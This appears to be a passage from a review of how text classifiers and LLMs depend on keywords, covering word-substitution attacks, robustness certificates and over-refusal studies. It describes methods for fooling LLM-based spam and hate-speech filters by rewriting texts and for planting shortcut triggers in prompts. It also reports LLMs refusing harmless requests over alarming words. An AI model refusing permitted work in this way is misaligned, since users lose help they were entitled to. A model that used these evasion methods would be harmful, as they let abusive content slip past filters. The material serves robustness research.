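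*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates certificates for ChatGPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chatbot. An LLM first shortens the text to its most informative words. The method then makes many versions by replacing random words with synonyms, groups the versions by meaning, and keeps only the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies these versions, and its most common answer becomes the final classification. The average certified size was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2. Wang and colleagues also ran RanMASK and another earlier method on the same shortened texts. With all three methods, the certified size was about 2.2 times as large on AG News as on SST-2.

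Wang and colleagues suggest that the SST-2 figure is lower because the texts are short and depend on a few emotional words. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations. The certificates cover changes to the shortened text, not the original.

The proof also wrongly assumes that two texts become identical once the program has replaced all the words in which they differ. The program chooses synonyms of the word it is replacing, so if an attacker has changed "great" to "dreadful", it will insert a synonym of "dreadful". The certified sizes are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than as guarantees.

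Wang and colleagues also tested mathematical word problems and reported an average certified size of 1.16 words. If this guarantee covered every one-word change, ChatGPT-3.5 would have to give the same answer to many problems after someone changed "three apples" to "five apples", which a correct solver can't do.

### TextFooler on seven datasets

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on seven datasets. The last column of the table is the average length times the average share of words changed, so it is approximate.

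| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share of words changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic | 4 | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9.5 |
| MR | Sentiment | 2 | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 2 | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 2 | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 |
| Fake News | Real or fake | 2 | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 |
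| SNLI | Inference | 3 | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 1.5 |
| MultiNLI | Inference | 3 | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 1.7 |

Accuracy under attack differs little between topic and sentiment classification, because the attack can keep changing words until it succeeds. The tasks differ more in the share of words it has to change. Against BERT, TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words in AG News items, which are classified by topic, but only 6.1% in IMDB reviews, which are classified by sentiment. The gap was similar for a convolutional network (15.2% and 3.5%) and an LSTM (18.6% and 5.1%), so it isn't specific to BERT.

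These percentages vary heavily with text length, even within one task, so they are weak evidence that classifying news topics depends on many words and classifying sentiment on few. TextFooler changed a smaller share of the words in IMDB reviews than in AG News items, but a larger number, about 13 compared with 9.5, because IMDB reviews are five times as long. MR and IMDB both contain film reviews with the same two labels, yet the share of words changed was almost three times as high on MR.

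A rough way to correct for length is to draw a straight line between the results for MR and IMDB. On that line, a 43-word film review would need between four and five changes, about half as many as an AG News item of that length. This supports the idea that evidence for a topic is more widely spread than evidence for sentiment. But the same line predicts about ten changes for a 152-word review, and Yelp reviews of that length needed 21. Yelp is a sentiment task, yet like AG News it needed about twice the predicted number, so the difference between topic and sentiment can't be the whole explanation.

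Inference pairs needed the fewest changes, fewer than two words on average. The hypotheses are so short that one word can decide how they relate to the premise. SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT also fooled other models more often than altered film reviews did. Two older inference models classified 55% and 58% of the altered pairs correctly, about 26 to 33 points below their usual accuracy. On IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM lost only about six points of accuracy.

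Other models would also change their answers if the attack had changed the correct label. In the test with human judges, the labels of original and altered SNLI pairs agreed 85% of the time, so changed labels could explain only about half of the drop. The models may also rely on the same spurious keywords.

### Real news to fake, and fake news to real

The result of an attack can also depend on the text's original label. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

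One possible reason is that the classifier treats any of several features, such as sensational wording, as a sign of fake news, and recognises real articles only by the absence of these signs. An attacker could then make a real article look fake by adding one sign, but to make a fake article look real, they would have to remove every sign, which could mean many keywords.

Jin and colleagues report that BERT's overall accuracy under attack was 19.3%, but not how often the attack made fake articles pass as real or real ones pass as fake. These two rates could differ greatly. If half the articles were fake and the attack fooled BERT on every real one, BERT would still classify about 39% of the fake ones correctly. Someone who wants to know whether fake articles can get past a filter would need the rate for fake articles alone.

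### Length, number of labels and effort

A longer text gives an attacker more words to replace, but it may also contain more evidence for the right label. Zeng and colleagues grouped texts by length to see which effect was stronger. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for the shortest and longest groups, with and without RanMASK.

| Texts | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, 11–20 words | 12.4% | 30.4% |
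| AG News, more than 50 words | 26.5% | 66.3% |
| SST-2, 1–10 words | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| SST-2, more than 40 words | 0.0% | 15.2% |

On AG News, RanMASK protected long items much better than short ones. On SST-2, its accuracy hardly changed with length, and ordinary RoBERTa did worse on longer sentences. Zeng and colleagues explain that a longer news item generally has more topic words, while a longer review sentence doesn't have many more sentiment words. This fits the results, but they didn't count the topic or sentiment words. They also used a masking rate of 90% for AG News and 30% for SST-2, and the longest SST-2 group had only 27 sentences.

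The number of labels also affects the comparison. Guessing is right 25% of the time on AG News and 50% of the time on SST-2, so the same accuracy is further above guessing on AG News. When the masking rate rose from 40% to 80%, RanMASK lost about 6% of its lead over guessing on AG News and 24% on SST-2, a wider gap between the tasks than raw accuracy shows. RanMASK's certificate also requires the right label to get more than half of the votes, but with four labels it can win with fewer, so the certificate may understate the robustness of topic classifiers.

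Extra labels can make an attack easier or harder. TextFooler succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, so it can push a text towards whichever wrong topic is closest. But if the lost confidence spreads evenly over three wrong topics, the right topic remains the most probable until its probability falls to 25%.

Results also depend on how many synonyms the attack can try for each word. In *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 16.5% on AG News and 0.9% on IMDB when it could try up to 50 synonyms per word. With a limit of 12, accuracy was 29.5% on AG News and 5.3% on IMDB. IMDB was more vulnerable under both limits, whereas Jin and colleagues found the two datasets about equally vulnerable. The ranking of tasks can therefore depend on the version of the attack and the model.

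Attackers also need information from the classifier. TextFooler relies on small falls in confidence, and a vote can hide them. If nearly all the masked copies of a text get the same label, changing one word may leave the vote at 100%, which gives the attack no sign of progress. Voting can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is. When Zeng and colleagues hid only 5% of the words in AG News items, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% with voting but 13.2% with averaging of the classifier's raw scores for all the copies. They recommend averaging when comparing defences. The next table uses averaging and shows the masking rate they chose for each task.

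| Dataset | Masking rate | Ordinary RoBERTa under TextFooler | RanMASK under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90% | 15.8% | 42.7% |
| IMDB | 30% | 0.5% | 23.5% |
| SNLI | 15% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| SST-2 | 30% | 5.4% | 8.9% |

RanMASK helped most on AG News, where it could hide most of the text. It helped least on SST-2 and SNLI, where texts are short and each word matters more. IMDB is again an exception, since ordinary RoBERTa did worst there but RanMASK raised its accuracy by 23 points.

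### Why long film reviews are still easy to attack

TextFooler is very effective on IMDB, which is hard to explain by the number of keywords alone. Film reviewers usually repeat their verdict, and people can classify most reviews with 70% of the text hidden. If only the number of keywords mattered, an attack should have to change many words.

Huang and colleagues make it possible to compare IMDB with other long texts. Their method, CERT-ED, resembles RanMASK but deletes words at random instead of masking them. Its certificate covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions. RanMASK's certificate doesn't cover deletions. The size of the CERT-ED certificate is

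r = ⌊log_q((2 + b − a)/2)⌋

where q is the deletion rate, a is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and b is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share. The brackets mean rounding down. The table gives results at a deletion rate of 90%, along with the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa model under TextFooler. LUN and SatNews are collections for detecting unreliable news.

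| Dataset | Average length | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified size | Ordinary RoBERTa under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 22.1% |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 8.0% |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 36.2% |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 64.6% |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 50.7% |

IMDB and Spam-assassin both have two labels and nearly the same average length, but the certified size is three times as large for the Spam-assassin emails. TextFooler was also much less successful on them. Neither length nor the number of labels can explain this difference.

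Classifiers may be more confident about spam because it is an easier task, judging by the ordinary accuracies. Comparing SatNews with IMDB partly tests this explanation, since ordinary RoBERTa was about equally accurate on both, but the certified size was 5 on SatNews and 2 on IMDB. However, SatNews articles are longer, and Huang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it took more than ten minutes. This limit probably made the longest texts look more robust against TextFooler, though it doesn't affect the certificates.

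The formula can also be used to work out how close the votes were. With two labels, b is roughly 1 − a, so the certified size is the whole-number part of log_q(1.5 − a). At a deletion rate of 90%, a unanimous vote gives the maximum size of 6. The median spam email reached this maximum, which requires the right label to have at least 97% of the votes. The median size for IMDB was 2, which corresponds to between 69% and 77% of the votes.

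The closer votes suggest that film reviews often contain evidence on both sides. A reviewer who likes a film may still complain about the pacing, for example. Suppose a review has ten words that each add 1 to a word-counting classifier's log-odds of "positive", and seven that each subtract 1. The total is 3, so replacing two favourable words with unfavourable ones lowers it to −1 and changes the answer. If an email has ten words that each add 1 to the log-odds of "spam" and none that subtract from it, an attacker has to replace six words in the same way to change the answer.

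## Keyword dependence in large language models used as classifiers

Most of the attacks described so far targeted small models fine-tuned on one labelled dataset. The certificates for ChatGPT-3.5 were an exception, and they showed the same gap between news topics and film reviews. Prompted LLMs can also depend on keywords, but they acquire this dependence in other ways, and attackers get less information from them.

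### Where the keywords come from

A prompted LLM has no task-specific training set from which to learn coincidences, such as "spielberg" appearing with praise. But during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, it learned to associate "dreadful" with complaints, and it may also have learned to associate a famous director with praise.

Pretrained associations can be hard to override. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares prompts whose examples are labelled correctly with prompts whose examples are systematically mislabelled. The wrong labels swap positive and negative for sentiment, and for inference they change entailment to neutral, neutral to contradiction, and contradiction to entailment. A model that learned the task only from the prompt would adopt the new labels, but according to the paper's title, small LLMs "cannot flip their labels". This helps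 when a keyword is genuine, since a few mislabelled examples won't make the model treat "dreadful" as positive. It also suggests that a few good examples may not remove a spurious association.

The examples in a prompt can create spurious keywords. Suppose a prompt contains two positive and two negative film reviews, and 40 common words each appear in a fifth of all reviews, independently of sentiment. The chance that a given word appears in both positive reviews and neither negative one is 0.2² × 0.8², or 2.6%. On average, about one of the 40 words will seem to signal praise perfectly, and another will seem to signal criticism perfectly. People who know what a film review is would ignore these coincidences.

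### Planting a keyword in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) deliberately created coincidences like this. They gave each model four labelled examples and added a trigger to the end of every example that had one particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. For instance, if the positive reviews in the prompt all end in "water", a model that relies on the trigger will classify "The plot is dreadful water" as positive. A person would find the last word odd but still recognise the review as negative.

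Adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than five percentage points, and adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than four. Larger drops therefore came from having the trigger in both. The table shows average results for OPT, a family of LLMs from Meta, across three sentiment datasets and one dataset of offensive social media posts.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Drop with planted word (points) | Drop with planted sentence (points) |
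|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 9 | 30 |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 5 | 31 |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 9 | 30 |
| 13 billion | 90% | 19 | 33 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the averages support this only weakly. With a planted word, the increase came almost entirely from the largest model, and with a planted sentence, size made little difference. They also compared two sizes of GPT-2, but the smaller one scored close to chance even on the original sentiment tests, so its small drops with the planted word don't show that it was resistant to that word.

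Planting the trigger in one of eight examples did more damage than planting it in four. This is surprising if the model learns from how often the trigger and the label occur together. The model may instead find the example most like the test text and copy its label. An odd sentence in only one example would make that example stand out.

These models are old, and none was trained to follow instructions as current LLMs are. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of later work, reports that LLMs are more likely to pick up content words and short phrases from prompt examples than stop words. Planting a word like "water" is therefore a more realistic test than planting "the".

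### Attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B

Many LLM services don't reveal label probabilities, so Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested attacks that use only the model's answer. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which newer models have since replaced, on detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims. They took 100 texts that a filter should catch from each dataset, or 300 from the second spam dataset, and attacked those that the model had classified correctly.

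The table compares two attacks. PromptAttack, an earlier method, has an LLM make standard changes such as typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases. Dynamic Deceptor, which Sultana and colleagues developed, has an LLM rewrite the whole text and try again if the first version fails.

| Attack success rate | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic Deceptor |
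|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1% | 52% | 0% | 64% |
| Spam, second dataset | 0% | 47% | 0% | 61% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Toxic comments | 0% | 75% | 0% | 86% |
| False political claims | 1% | 65% | 0% | 100% |

Of the two, PromptAttack is closer to a word-level attack, and it fooled each model on at most one text per dataset. This suggests that large models are robust to synonyms that an attacker chooses without knowing which words matter. But the study didn't test a guided search like TextFooler's. The texts were also clear cases, including "severe" toxic comments and the most blatant category of false claims, so changing one word was unlikely to change the classification.

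Dynamic Deceptor's high success rates are even harder to interpret because human readers didn't label the altered texts. Instead, an LLM rated each one's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. In one example, a tweet that used an insult to rate a woman's looks became one that rated "this person". GPT-4o no longer classified it as hateful or offensive, and many readers would agree. In another, the claim that a politician was responsible for a government loan guarantee became the claim that the politician "supported" it, which could be true even if the original was false.

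Sultana and colleagues inspected altered comments by hand and found that they often seemed less aggressive. Calculating a corrected success rate would require human labels.

An LLM used to judge similarity can detect a reversal of meaning that TextFooler's sentence filter misses. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence about a project's "complete success" with one about its "complete failure". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o gave it 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. But GPT-4o gave the altered hate-speech texts an average score of 8.6 for similarity to the originals, even though the rewriting had often removed the offence.

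### Search results and reward models

Some language models score texts instead of labelling them. A reranker scores search results by their relevance to a query. A reward model scores answers written by an LLM, and developers use these scores to train the LLM. If either model relies too heavily on a few words, it may give a poor text a high score.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests attacks on both kinds of model and on the retrievers that find passages for a reranker to sort. One attack replaces words with plausible alternatives from ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. It keeps the 16 best versions after each step and continues for up to 512 steps. The attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage reaches first place, or if an answer that people rejected scores higher than the one they preferred. The average number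 of steps indicates how much of the text the attack has to change.

Tamber and colleagues argue that failures are easy to define for scoring models, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one. But swapping words can make an irrelevant passage relevant. For someone who wants to know when a pharmacy opens, replacing "museum" with "pharmacy" in "The museum opens at nine" turns an irrelevant passage into a good answer. An attack with up to 512 steps could replace every word in a short passage, so these tests also need human readers to check whether the altered passage is still irrelevant.

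Another of their tests largely avoids this problem by inserting an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages into a good text. The added sentence shouldn't improve the text, so any increase in the text's score counts as a failure.

Tamber and colleagues also train models to resist such changes. If s(x) is the score of the original text and s(x′) the score of a version with one small change, the training adds a penalty proportional to

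max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

If the original scores 2.0, an altered version that scores 2.3 gets a penalty proportional to 0.09, and one that scores 1.8 gets no penalty. Training against one kind of change often gave little protection against others, and training against several kinds together worked better.

These attacks usually allow many changes, so they don't isolate the effect of a single word. UNMASK instead looks for particular words and patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied it to preference data for reward models.

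### Alarming words in harmless requests

An LLM that decides whether to answer a request is also classifying text, with "answer" and "refuse" as the labels. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, sometimes because it contains an alarming word. Someone who asks how to kill a process, for example, usually wants to stop a computer program. XSTest, a widely used test set, pairs safe requests like this one with unsafe counterparts, as *CourtGuard* (2026) explains. A model can't do well on both halves by refusing every request that contains "kill" or by answering every request. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless requests that look unsafe.

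Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight (downloadable) LLMs refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8%, and Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7%. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%. Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced many of them.

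Some refusals resemble the false alarms of older toxicity classifiers. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. In a similar example from Sultana and colleagues, the open-source classifier Detoxify gave a toxicity score of 0.97 to a sentence that told people not to use a particular insult.

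In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether single words cause refusals by changing one word at a time, since a refusal rate alone can't prove this. They used eight open-weight models, which were five sizes of Qwen3.5 plus Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. In harmless OR-Bench requests that a model tended to refuse, they replaced the word that seemed most responsible with a less alarming synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word in the same requests changed the rate by no more than 2 points.

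This is good evidence that individual words cause some false alarms. However, LLMs rather than people checked that the requests kept their meaning. The replacements also had to be words not associated with harm, so some of the new requests may have been more clearly harmless than the originals. For example, "stop a process" is less ambiguous than "kill a process", even to a person.

Adding an alarming word can also cause a refusal. Zhang and colleagues added sexual terms, slurs and similar words to the end of harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they added neutral words. But in nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person who received an ordinary question followed by a slur might also wonder what the writer wanted, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a mistake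 than the synonym experiment.

To find out whether alarming words have a common effect inside a model, Zhang and colleagues added 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to 96 prompts. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began its answer. For prompt p and word pair w, they split the difference between the two states into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

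Here μ is the average effect of an alarming word, A(p) is the part that depends on the prompt, B(w) is the part that depends on the word, and I(p, w) is the part specific to the combination. In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences, A(p) for 32%, B(w) for 15% and I(p, w) for 23%. The average effect's share was thus twice that of the differences between words. Of the 24 alarming words, 21 shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also affected refusals least.

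A word's effect still depends heavily on the prompt. Among about 71,600 words, "bomb" ranked above 97% of the others in its effect on requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, but above only 70% in its effect on requests that it almost always answered. The rankings also differ between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight.

False alarms can affect people with good reasons to use alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defend computer systems against attacks. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. The paper calls these words the dominant predictor of refusal, but they can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so if the two groups cover all the conversations, only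 about 5% of requests contained such a word, and those requests would account for about 38 of the 291 refusals.

The paper describes the requests without these words as equivalent in meaning. But the requests came from real conversations, so those with "exploit" may also have differed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues' synonym test is better evidence of cause and effect because it changes only one word.

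### How safety training creates false alarms

Developers train LLMs on examples of requests to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that this training creates spurious keywords, much as a biased set of film reviews does. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". If these phrases appear mostly in requests the model learns to refuse, it may learn to treat them as reasons for refusal.

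To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A version of Llama 3 without the usual safety training refused 4% of these harmless remainders. After fine-tuning only on refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary requests with helpful answers made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the remainders to be much less like the training requests, so the model was partly reacting to specific wording.

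Adding the harmless remainders to the training data, with helpful answers, worked better than adding a general collection of ordinary requests, even though there were only 248 remainders and about 22,000 ordinary requests. On a set of school maths problems, refusals fell from 96% to 1%. Maths problems rarely contain alarming words, so a model that refused 96% of them must have learned something much broader than a list of such words. On the hard part of OR-Bench, where requests look unsafe, the model trained with the remainders still refused 59%, down from almost 100%.

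These experiments used small models with deliberately simple safety training, so the refusal rates don't describe commercial LLMs. The results also depend on the keyword test Xue and colleagues used, which counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

Recent commercial models vary in how often they refuse harmless requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested over 120 LLMs and found that models with stronger safety training generally refused more harmless requests. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety but refused a third of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that Claude Sonnet 5 refused harmless coding requests related to cybersecurity more often than Sonnet 4.6 in tests.

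Some systems also have separate classifiers that can block a request. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers intervened, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one set of benchmarks, mostly science questions. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still intervene more often than Opus 5's. These figures don't measure the effect of individual words, because a classifier may block a question about viruses for its subject, however the user phrases it.

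### Larger models and reasoning models

None of these studies gave people and LLMs the same texts before and after a keyword swap, so they can't show whether larger models respond more like human readers. The indirect evidence doesn't suggest that models improve steadily with size.

In Zhang and colleagues' main synonym test, which used a separate word ranking for each model, refusals fell most for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B (29 percentage points), and least for Llama-3.2-3B (5 points). Llama had refused only 13% of the requests to begin with, so its rate could not have fallen by more than 13 points, and the difference between the two drops doesn't mean that Qwen was six times as sensitive to words.

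Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates depended more on a model's family than on its size or generation. Llama models refused relatively many harmless requests and Qwen models relatively few, which the researchers attribute to differences in training after pretraining. A larger model from a family that refuses often may therefore produce more false alarms than a smaller model from a family that refuses less.

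Larger models may even be easier to influence with irrelevant text. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts unrelated to a task that made a model give a particular kind of answer, such as an even number or a wrong option. The effect was clearest in Qwen models and seemed to grow with their size. This fits the results for the largest OPT model, but a prompt found by a long search is very different from a single synonym in a review.

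There is even less evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model could, in principle, work out that "process" refers to a computer program before it responds to "kill". Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen3.5 models, so their results don't show whether it helps. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless OR-Bench requests. But its developers built it from a Qwen model, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused just 0.8% without such reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the low rate. A model can also have a low refusal rate because it answers nearly everything, whether or not it has understood the words.

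How developers train a smaller model can matter more than its size. Deniz and colleagues tested LLMs on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, which contain altered texts for sentiment, inference and paraphrase tasks. Two models with the same underlying design scored 56.9 and 2.6 out of 100. They attribute the lower score to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, without further training to correct the smaller model's own outputs. Guessing would score far above 2.6 on tasks with two or three labels, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The score is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the model depended on keywords.
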